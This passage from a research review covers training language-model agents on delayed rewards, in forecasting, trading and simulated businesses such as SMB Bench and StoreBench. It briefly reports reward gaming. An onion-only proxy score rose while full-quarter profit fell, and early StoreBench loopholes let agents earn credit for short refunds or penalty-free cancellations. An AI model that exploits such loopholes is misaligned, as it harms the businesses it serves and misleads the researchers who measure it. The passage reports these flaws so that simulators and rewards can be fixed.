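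The model may also have learned the answer in its original training. *Future-as-Label* assumes that all its training events came after Qwen3's knowledge cutoff. But according to Chandak and colleagues, Qwen3 has no official cutoff, and its developers released it in April 2025. The training forecasts date from July 2024 to January 2025, and the test forecasts start in February 2025, so Qwen3's original training data could include some of the results. The model had the same information before the forecasting training, so this information cannot fully explain the improvement unless that training made the model better at using it.

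Training on one question can leak the answer to another. For example, the winner of an election reveals something about who won the primaries. Sorting questions by date prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues object that it teaches the model to forecast only a short way ahead, because the model has always been trained on what happened just before. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between sorted and shuffled training.

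### Testing for leaks

Researchers can run a simple test for shortcuts in the questions themselves. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions in one machine-written set. Researchers can also have a language model inspect the evidence. Turtel and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to find test questions whose news stories contained later information, and Afifi and colleagues used Claude Haiku to check each search result.

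Memory is harder to test. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) studies models that predict the economy from central-bank statements. In one test, the model gets only a date and has to say what happened next. A correct answer could come from memory or from a reasonable guess that inflation would continue to rise, so the paper also compares versions of one model whose training texts end at different dates. If a version does better specifically on outcomes that its texts could have covered, it probably remembers them. But a single year has too few varied outcomes to show whether a model remembers individual quarters.

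Questions about the real future are the cleanest test, but a short live test includes few of them. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) used 126 Polymarket questions from August 31 to September 5, 2026. At that size, a measured accuracy of 70 percent has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, or more if the questions depend on the same news.

### Waiting one day

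Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained agents on events that had not yet happened. Their system collects questions from 72 websites and selects 500 a day. It then follows a fixed timetable:

1. At 20:00, the agent searches the web and forecasts events due to settle the next day. It makes four attempts at each question, and the system stores every rollout.
2. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the results, adds the reward (minus the Brier score) to each stored rollout and updates the model with GRPO.

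Han and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days. They tested each original model and its eight daily versions on the same 500 questions on the same day, so that no version had more recent news. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved with each day of training. The gains carried over to questions in other formats, where some of the trained agents did better than GPT-5.4 with web search.

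Waiting prevents the answer from leaking, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could still find betting odds on the web. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning to find and copy other people's forecasts. Afifi and colleagues' results suggest that this could matter a lot. When models could see the market price, they all scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189. Hiding the price worsened the commercial models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the largest training effect measured in the study.

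### What changes when the wait is longer

In FutureWorld, the agent makes its forecasts half an hour before the model is updated on the previous day's questions, so the model has already changed once by the time those forecasts are rewarded. With daily updates and a 90-day wait, the model would have changed 90 times, and the reward would reflect what worked for the old policy.

Importance weighting can correct for the difference between the policy that generated a rollout and the policy being trained, but the weights become unreliable as the policies diverge. GRPO normally limits the weights' influence to keep updates stable. Turtel and colleagues (2025) set the upper limit at 1.2 for the ratio of a word's new probability to its old one. A successful word choice whose probability has already risen from 0.5 to 0.7 has a ratio of 1.4, so it gets no further reinforcement. Much of an old rollout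 may therefore contribute nothing to training.

Forecasting tasks can avoid stale rollouts because a known result can score any forecast, including one made later. The system can save the question and the evidence available at the time, then have the current model make a new forecast once the answer is known. This requires an archive of everything the agent might search for, and it brings back the risk of leaks. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) provides replayable environments of this kind and hides market probabilities as well as results. The wholesaler could not do the same, because the profit from an old order does not show what a different order would have earned.

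Results that arrive early can also be unrepresentative. Suppose 1,000 questions each ask whether an event will happen within 100 days, and the true rate is 30 percent, with the 300 events spread evenly over the period. After 50 days, 150 questions have settled as yes and none as no, because a question can't settle as no until the deadline. A learner that uses only the settled questions would estimate a rate of 100 percent, while one that counts the open questions as no would estimate 15 percent.

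Statisticians call the open cases *censored*, because the learner has seen only part of the waiting time. In 2014, Olivier Chapelle proposed a model for the same problem in online advertising, where a purchase can follow a click days later. It estimates the probability p that a purchase will ever happen and the rate λ at which purchases arrive among customers who will buy. The likelihood of each record is

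```
purchase after d days:         p · λ · e^(−λd)
no purchase yet after e days:  (1 − p) + p · e^(−λe)
```

The second line adds the chance that the customer will never buy to the chance that they will buy later. Suppose the wholesaler sends free samples to restaurants, 30 percent of the restaurants eventually open an account, and those that do take 30 days on average. A restaurant that has not opened an account after 30 days still has a 14 percent chance of doing so, and after 90 days the chance falls to 2 percent.

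The model needs some training examples that were followed for a long time. If 60 percent of restaurants would eventually open an account, taking 60 days on average, about 2.9 percent would have done so after three days. If only 30 percent would, taking 30 days on average, the figure is also about 2.9 percent. Three days of data can barely distinguish the two cases, although one offer is worth twice as much as the other.

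FutureWorld has a censoring problem even with a one-day wait. Over five days, the system found no results for an average of 35.65 percent of questions and discarded them. Some events had been postponed, and some websites published late. If postponed events are missing from the training data, the model may learn that events usually happen on schedule. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

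The world can also change during the wait. A reward for a forecast made last year reflects last year's prices and governments. Collecting many questions does not necessarily help, because one election or pandemic can affect thousands of them. If the errors on 500 questions have an average correlation of only 0.05, they are about as informative as 19 independent questions.

### The cost of delay in theory

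Bandit theory studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among the same options and sees the reward of each choice. The learner's performance is usually measured by *regret*, the reward it loses by not always choosing the single best option. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) proves upper limits on the regret that delay adds.

If the average reward of each option stays the same over time, the cost is a fixed addition:

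```
regret with delay  ≤  regret without delay  +  Σ Δ_i · G_i
```

Δ_i is how much worse option i is than the best one, and G_i is the expected maximum number of results for that option still outstanding at once. Suppose the wholesaler chooses between two suppliers every day and learns the result of each choice 90 days later. If the worse supplier costs $100 a day more, the delay adds at most $9,000 to the wholesaler's total costs, however many years it trades.

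If rewards can change in any way over time, the delay multiplies the known limit on regret instead of adding to it. The method used to reach this limit runs 91 copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy receives the result of its last choice before it chooses again, but learns from only one result in 91. When regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of choices, this multiplies the limit by √91, or about 9.5.

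Matching lower limits exist only when the learner can see the reward of every option, as a forecaster can, so Joulani and colleagues did not prove that delay must hurt bandit learners this much. The finding that delay adds a fixed amount of loss also holds only if a result's delay is unrelated to its value, which is false when a yes arrives sooner than a no. The theory applies when each choice has its own reward, but the wholesaler has one profit figure for a whole quarter of choices.

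### From forecasting to trading

Turtel and colleagues (2025) simulated trading by having each model bet one share on every Polymarket question in the test set. The models chose which side to bet on, but not how much to stake. The ReMax model made $52 on bets costing $433, and o1 made $39. The researchers used these profits to evaluate the models, not as a training reward.

The ReMax model made money even though the market's forecasts were more accurate on average. Suppose a share that pays $1 if an event happens costs $0.50, the true chance is 60 percent, and the model's forecast is 95 percent. The model's error is larger than the market's, but it buys the underpriced share and earns an average of 10 cents per share before fees. Almost all of the model's profit came from questions where the market price was between 40 and 60 percent. When the price was close to 0 or 100 percent, the model's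 bets did no better than chance.

The size of the error matters once the model chooses its own stake. The *Kelly rule*, which maximises long-run growth if the probabilities are right, stakes this share of the trader's money:

```
(forecast − price) / (1 − price)
```

With the correct forecast of 60 percent, the trader stakes 20 percent and the money typically grows by about 2 percent per bet. With a forecast of 95 percent, the trader stakes 90 percent and typically loses about 41 percent per bet. The trader bets on the same side in both cases, so a test with one-share bets gives both forecasts the same score.

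Market returns are also a much noisier reward than Brier scores. Suppose a trading policy gains 0.05 percent a day on average, and its daily return has a standard deviation of 2 percent. The average gain would take 6,400 trading days, or about 25 years, to reach twice its standard error. If market-wide movements explain three quarters of the variance, subtracting them reduces this to 1,600 days, or more than six years.

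Running many trades at once helps less than it seems to, because their outcomes can depend on the same event. A policy that bets everything on one side of a close election will look excellent about half the time. If it wins, training on returns will reinforce both the bets and the overconfidence behind them. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods so that one event cannot decide the ranking.

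*The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, finds that many studies report accuracy or correlation without a realistic trading test. It recommends repeated tests on later periods that account for trading costs and for the effect of the trader's own orders on prices. When a trade is small enough to leave the price almost unchanged, its result also shows what the opposite trade would have earned. This is the main advantage of forecasting, and it is lost when a trade is large enough to change the outcome. The 2026 survey of forecasting agents notes that nobody has tested whether Chandak and colleagues' gains carry over to trading with real money.

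The Brier score also doesn't account for the stakes of a question. A forecaster who correctly gives a rare event a 5 percent chance each time scores 0.0475 on average, so perfect foresight would improve the score by less than 0.05 per question. Paleka and colleagues show that a benchmark can therefore rank a model that is slightly better at questions with near-even odds above one that foresees every rare event. For the wholesaler, the rare event might be losing all its restaurant accounts.

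Even ideal forecasts can lead to bad decisions. In the earlier discount example, hidden demand made discounts look harmful even though they helped. A model whose only input is whether there was a discount gets its best possible Brier score by forecasting the recorded success rates, 48 percent with a discount and 62 percent without. A buyer who used those forecasts to choose would stop offering discounts. To correct the mistake, someone would have to vary the discount independently of demand, in the real business or in a simulator.

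## Training for business decisions in simulators

In a simulator, researchers can change one decision, or one fact about the market, and keep everything else the same. Bansal and colleagues did both with SMB Bench, the simulated wholesaler from the first section. They tested 16 leading language models over 859 quarters, then used some of the recorded quarters to train a smaller open model.

### How early decisions return later

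SMB Bench contains six produce wholesalers. Each morning the model starts a new conversation and carries over only what it wrote in its notebook. It can query the records, compare suppliers' offers, place orders and switch on protection for any restaurant account. When the warehouse runs short of goods for a protected account, the simulator buys them at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

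Ordering too little makes the sales log understate demand. If a shop sells 9 kilograms of potatoes on a day when the shelf is empty for 8 of its 16 opening hours, shoppers probably wanted about 18, but the log shows 9. Restaurants without protection may also cut their orders weeks after a short delivery. Protection prevents that, but it uses cash the buyer needs for its next wholesale orders.

The simulator runs each business in three versions: a normal quarter, a customer-loss quarter, and a supplier-shock quarter. Short deliveries affect later orders in the customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters, but not in the normal quarter. In the supplier-shock quarter, the cheapest supplier also deteriorates from Day 21. The buyer sees the same information on the first morning of all three.

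Bansal and colleagues also ran three programs that use no language model. The first is a fixed buying rule that takes the last 14 days of sales, corrects them for empty shelves, and orders enough from the cheapest supplier to last until a day and a half after delivery. The second is a scripted expert that protects every account from the start and combines orders to save delivery fees. The third is a solver that is given information about the future.

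| Buyer | Average quarterly profit | Normal quarters | Changed quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver with perfect foresight | $16,923 | | |
| Scripted expert | $10,795 | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest of the 16 models) | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

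Only three of the 16 models beat the fixed rule. Claude Fable 5.2 was one of them because of the normal quarters, where it was about $2,500 ahead. In the changed quarters, which test delayed consequences, it was ahead by $48.

### Recording a problem and acting on it

Bansal and colleagues examined nine of the models in more detail. Across these models, short deliveries drove customers away in 323 quarters. The models linked falling orders to their own shortfalls in writing in 69 of those 323 quarters (21.4 percent), and they also protected all six accounts within three mornings in only 12 (3.7 percent). Grok 4.7 recorded the link in 26 quarters but did not protect all six accounts that quickly in any of them.

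These percentages make some models look worse than they were. A buyer that protects its customers from the start has few losses to explain, so its quarters count against it in both percentages. In the customer-loss quarters, Gemini 4 Argon had protected every account by Day 14.

Other evidence points to a gap between the models' notes and their purchases. In 107 of 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60 percent of that amount. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 50 notes after shortages calling for more stock, but raised their orders in only 8 of those cases. When Bansal and colleagues replayed the episodes with the missing orders added, the quarter's result improved by 1.3 to 2.7 percent of sales.

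The matched quarters also guard against treating any change in behaviour as learning. Between Day 14 and Day 88, Claude Fable 5.1 raised the share of customer orders it protected by 13.2 percentage points in customer-loss quarters and by 25.6 points in normal quarters, where nothing was driving customers away. The increase in customer-loss quarters is therefore not evidence that it was responding to losing customers. Across the nine models, protection rose by an average of only 1.5 points more in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones, and no model showed a clear response.

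Some individual runs did respond. In one, Gemini 4 Argon protected two accounts on Day 2 and left four exposed, in effect running a small experiment on its customers. On Day 10 it detected that only the exposed accounts had cut their orders, by 40 to 50 percent, and it protected those four the same morning.

### Practising from a late morning

The open model is Qwen3.8-27B, and the first section introduced its late-quarter training. The system picks a quarter that a leading model has already played at one of four training businesses, then picks a morning between Day 60 and Day 85. It replays the recorded actions up to that morning to restore the exact stock, cash and customers. Qwen then finishes the quarter four times, facing the same random events as the recorded run. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it beats the recorded profit, and 0 if it falls short or crashes.

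Profit earned before the chosen morning is the same in every attempt and in the recorded run, so it cancels out of the comparison. Unlike VinePPO, the method does not use its continuations to score individual steps.

With R̄ for the average reward of the four attempts, the advantage of attempt i is

```
A_i = (R_i − R̄) / R̄
```

If one attempt in four wins, the success rate R̄ is 0.25. The winner gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = +3, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25)/0.25 = −1. If three win, each winner gets +0.33 and the loser gets −1. A rare win therefore counts for much more than a common one. Dividing by the success rate makes the learner roughly maximise the logarithm of its chance of winning, so raising that chance from 5 to 10 percent counts as much as raising it from 50 to 100 percent.

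In one group of attempts that started on Day 66, the recorded quarter had ended with a loss of $3,953. Only one attempt did better, losing $3,693, and it was also the only one to protect all the customers on Day 82. Training reinforced everything the model wrote in that attempt, including the decision to protect the customers, with an advantage of +3.

Bansal and colleagues had first tried training an earlier Qwen model to imitate 65,235 tool calls from the 44 most profitable runs. The model got better at predicting the next token, but when it had to finish 24 quarters from Day 60, errors ended 17 of them early, and it never beat the recorded run. The researchers suggest that the records lacked the private reasoning behind the calls, so the model copied long sequences of actions without the reasoning that had kept track of them.

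### Why rewarding dollars went wrong

Bansal and colleagues tried a dollar reward, which seems to carry more information than a win or a loss. They used it with the leave-one-out baseline, which multiplies each attempt's difference from the group average by 4/3. But a crashed attempt scored −$65,000, a far larger loss than a finished quarter was likely to produce. An attempt could crash because of a badly formatted tool call or a response that exceeded the length limit.

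Suppose the recorded run lost $2,500 and one of the four attempts crashes. With dollars counted in thousands, the advantages are:

| Attempt | Profit | Advantage, dollar reward | Advantage, win or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$2,000 | +22.0 | +3 |
| 2 | −$3,000 | +20.7 | −1 |
| 3 | −$4,000 | +19.3 | −1 |
| 4 | crash, −$65,000 | −62.0 | −1 |

With the dollar reward, the model learns to repeat attempts 2 and 3 almost as strongly as attempt 1, although both did worse than the recorded run. If attempt 4 had finished with a $5,000 loss, the dollar advantages would have been +2.0, +0.7, −0.7 and −2.0.

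In the actual training, attempts that finished in groups with a crash received an average advantage of about +15. Some of these were long attempts that had barely avoided the length limit, which may explain why the model's responses grew longer and crashes became more common. Over the first four updates, the share of attempts that finished fell from 100 to 69 percent with the dollar reward, compared with 94 percent for the win-or-loss reward from the same starting mornings. The two training recipes also calculated advantages differently, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward.

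The win-or-loss reward also discards information. It gives a $94 shortfall the same reward as a crash, and a narrow win the same reward as a large one. A smaller crash penalty or a cap on losses might have kept more of this information, though the penalty has to be large enough that crashing is never advantageous.

### Why better onion orders lowered profit

Bansal and colleagues had started with a simpler reward, which covered only onions and scored each morning's order by its estimated margin compared with that of the fixed buying rule. The scores rose during training, but profit over the full 90 days fell, and the improvement did not carry over to other businesses.

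The score did not account for how one order affects others. Several products share a truck, and a supplier charges an extra fee if the whole order is too small. Today's onions compete with yesterday's for shoppers and may spoil. Money spent on onions cannot pay for emergency goods for a restaurant. In early versions trained by imitation, the warehouse refused up to 306 cases in a quarter because it had no room for them. This is proxy over-optimisation. Grading the whole quarter avoids it because the final profit reflects the fees and waste.

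An early reward can account for some of a decision's delayed effects. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) simulates an online clothes shop and can reward a learner for each half-day's change in net assets, with unsold stock counted at its salvage value. Suppose coats cost $1,000, have a salvage value of $400 and sell for $1,800 twenty periods after they arrive. With a discount factor of 0.97, rewarding cash flow gives the purchase a discounted value of −$21, because the cost comes first and the sale is heavily discounted. Counting the coats at salvage value raises this to $161. The undiscounted rewards still add up to the true profit of $800. But the purchase brings an immediate reward of −$600, so a learner with a low enough discount factor would still buy too little.

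### The sealed test

Bansal and colleagues kept one business out of all their development work until the end. They ran the model there for 12 quarters with the training and 12 without it, using the same instructions. The average profits were:

| Quarter | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −$4,748 | −$3,557 |
| Customer loss | −$2,641 | −$1,578 |
| Supplier shock | −$10,564 | −$8,352 |
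| All | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The clearest change was in consistency. The model switched off customer protection partway through a quarter 5.8 times on average before training and 1.0 times after. Both before and after training, it identified about 85 percent of the time that empty shelves were hiding demand, so training seems to have changed its decisions more than its ability to detect the problem.

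The average gain in profit was $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be due to chance. Much of the gain comes from one pair of quarters with a supplier shock, in which the model lost $13,913 before training and $3,182 after. Without that pair, the average gain is about $650. The number of quarters that lost more than $10,000 fell from three to one, which is too small a difference to show whether training helped.

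Rewriting the instructions probably helped more than training the model. On another business, which Bansal and colleagues used for development, average profit rose from −$8,599 to +$2,419. The new instructions accounted for $9,815 of that rise and training for $1,203. The $1,203 gain depends on counting one failed quarter of the untrained model as a $25,000 loss. Among completed quarters, the untrained model did slightly better, and the selection rule chosen in advance picked it over the trained one.

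After training, the model finished ahead of 8 of the 16 leading models on the sealed business. But it had the improved instructions and the others had only the basic ones, so this is not a comparison of the models' abilities.

### What late practice leaves out

Each training attempt covered at most the last 30 days of a quarter. A shortfall on Day 80 may not drive a restaurant away before the quarter ends, so the final profit includes a charge for the orders expected to be lost from damaged accounts over the next 28 days. That charge lets the model learn to look after its customers from late-quarter training. But the model never trained on the first 60 days, when a buyer builds up stock and finds reliable suppliers.

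This gap was expensive in the sealed test. The trained model kept its customers protected, but it held less than one day's stock while deliveries took 1.3 days on average. It therefore spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency goods, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. For about 90 percent of that spending, the buyer could have ordered the goods earlier from a wholesaler and had the credit to do so.

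The instructions may be partly responsible. They required the model to keep no more stock than it could sell before the shop marked it down, which for many products happened after two days. But the markdown applied only to walk-in shoppers, while restaurants still paid full price. Bansal and colleagues have not replayed these quarters with larger orders, so they cannot say how much profit the rule cost.

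### Five other simulated businesses

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts a model in charge of a software start-up. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) simulates an electronics importer, and *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket. StoreBench, which simulates a clothes shop, has tasks of 30 to 45 days and one that lasts a year. The oldest of these is *Vending-Bench* (2025), where each decision about a vending machine is simple but the run is long. *AutoVend* (2026) describes its successor, Vending-Bench 2, which covers a simulated year and has a version in which several agents compete.

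| Benchmark | Length | What it measures | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMB Bench | 90 days | Response to damage from the buyer's own decisions | 3 of 16 models beat a fixed rule |
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | Final cash after many linked decisions | 3 of 16 models ended their best run with more cash than they started with; none beat a fixed rule |
| STOCKTAKE | 26 weeks | Diagnosis and cost, separately | 2 of 4 models did worse than a rule that ignores warning signs |
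| StoreBench | 30–45 days, or a year | Profit, reliable service and attendance | None of 7 models matched a scripted operator on the shorter tasks |
| RetailBench | 180 days | Survival, net worth and sales | 2 of 7 models lasted the full period |
| Vending-Bench | Long run | Coherence over time | Performance often deteriorated |

Comparisons with simple rules need care because a rule can contain a lot of knowledge about its simulator. Chen and colleagues searched over many versions of their rule and reported the best one, which turned $1 million into $15.8 million. Each model had only three runs, with no such search beforehand. The RetailBench reference policy has access to information that the models lack. It finished with a net worth of about 131,500, while the best model fell from a starting budget of 30,000 to 24,400. Some of that gap reflects the missing information rather than bad decisions.

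Deb and Krishnan designed STOCKTAKE to separate the two. Six hidden factors, such as port congestion and supplier health, change over time regardless of what the importer does. A reference program sees the same weekly dashboard as the model, calculates the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action. The score is

```
skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference)
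```

In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. The model therefore saved $562 relative to the simple rule, compared with $2,169 for the reference, which gives a skill of about 0.26. The reference has an advantage because it uses the true probabilities, while the model gets only a description in words.

Each of the four models identified 84 to 88 percent of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their average skill ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 to −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When a port became congested, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the problem but then stopped ordering by sea, because it counted goods stuck behind the congestion as available stock. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ordered too much during a two-week canal closure, requesting 80 units when it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way.

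Diagnosis was much rarer in SMB Bench, probably because the task is harder. In STOCKTAKE, Deb and Krishnan describe the possible problems in the prompt and require a written explanation every week, whereas the SMB Bench buyer has to discover that its own shortfalls drive customers away. STOCKTAKE therefore tests whether a model acts well on a problem it knows about, but not whether it can learn how its own actions change its environment.

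### How the set-up affects the score

The software around a model can change its results as much as the choice of model does. On StoreBench's shorter tasks, the best model scored 0.700 and the scripted operator 0.764. On the year-long task, four models scored about 0.97. That task had no sudden shocks, and it ran in Claude Code, a commercial program for running agents, so Raghuvanshi and colleagues cannot tell which difference led to the higher scores. On CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code than in the minimal software that the benchmark's researchers wrote.

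Chance also affects the results. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in its best CEO-Bench run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. CEO-Bench and RetailBench both rank models by their best run, which favours models with erratic results. For a firm that could run its business only once, the risk of bankruptcy would matter more than the best result.

The human scores in StoreBench also depend on which attempts are counted. Eleven people with experience in online retail averaged 0.708, slightly above the best model. But this average includes some second attempts, two of them after coaching. Counting only each person's earliest completed attempt lowers the average to 0.656, below two of the models.

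### From one simulated task to another

Training produced the larger measured gain on StoreBench. Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on five tasks of 7 to 15 days, then tested it on 11 different tasks of 30 to 45 days in the same shop. The model's average score rose from 0.136 to 0.373, and the share of runs that ended in profit rose from 3 to 72 percent.

They first had to change the reward. The official score gives every shop with heavy losses a 0 for profit, and the untrained model almost always lost money, so the attempts in each group scored about the same. They extended the scale below 0 so that a small loss would score higher than a large one during training.

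The trained model mainly learned to keep up with routine work. It shipped 89 percent of orders on time, up from 65 percent, and handled 45 percent of returns, up from 16 percent. It rarely changed prices and ordered less stock than before. Some of the improvement came from using fewer steps per day, because the test stopped every run after 150 steps and the untrained model usually ran out of steps about halfway through. A script that ships every order and makes no other decisions still scored higher, at 0.463.

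In both training studies, the model's greater consistency at routine duties carried over, but its judgement about buying improved little. SMB Bench is the harder test of transfer because the sealed business was new to the model, although it follows the same simulated rules as the others. Despite the shared rules, one skill did not carry over. On the development business, where another supplier also delivered in one day, the trained buyer moved some orders away from the cheapest supplier after it deteriorated. On the sealed business, where the alternatives took two days, the buyer gave the failing supplier an even larger share.

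### From a simulator to a real firm

Neither training study tested its model in a real firm, so the evidence about real organisations is indirect and comes mostly from how closely the simulators resemble real businesses. Bansal and colleagues based shopping patterns on public retail data and checked the workflow with wholesalers. StoreBench runs on commerce software that real shops use. RetailBench takes its products, prices and sales patterns from a grocery chain's records, but Zhang and colleagues caution that it is not meant to forecast a real shop's finances.

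A simulator can have realistic details and still get the consequences of a decision wrong. Sales records can show how many onions people buy on a Tuesday, but they may contain little information about how a restaurant reacts to its third short delivery. Bansal and colleagues had to specify that reaction themselves, and the value of protecting customers depends on it. On the development business, two new instructions, one of them to protect every account from the first day, raised profit by about $10,600 in customer-loss quarters and lowered it by about $9,300 in normal ones. If every quarter were one of these two kinds, the instructions would raise average profit only if at least 47 percent were customer-loss quarters. These figures come from a handful of runs, but a firm with more patient customers could lose money by following the same instructions.

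The choice of tasks adds to this risk. Bansal and colleagues kept only delayed effects that cost an inattentive buyer at least 0.25 percent of revenue in four or more of the six businesses. They dropped others, such as a decline in suppliers' quality, because the damage was too small. This makes the test more informative, but a buyer trained on it faces serious delayed effects in two out of three quarters, which may be far more often than a real buyer does.

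A simulator can also reward conduct that would harm a real business. In an early version of StoreBench, a shop earned full credit for handling a return even if it refunded only 80 cents on the dollar, and it could cancel all its open orders at the end without a penalty. Raghuvanshi and colleagues found and corrected nine such faults, two of which penalised honest behaviour. To guard against known exploits, they then added a scripted policy that tries all of them, and it now scores only 0.04. In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues used explicit rules for most outcomes because a language model playing a supplier, as in Vending-Bench, can reward promises that no real supplier would accept.

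A direct test would assign the trained buyer to randomly chosen branches of a real firm. If profits varied as much as they did in the sealed test, a gain of $1,489 would be twice its standard error after about 28 quarters with the trained buyer and 28 without it. That would take a single wholesaler 14 years, or a firm with 56 similar branches one quarter. A smaller firm could not rely on earlier signs alone, such as how often the buyer drops its protection of customers, because in the sealed test the trained buyer rarely dropped protection and still lost money on emergency purchases.
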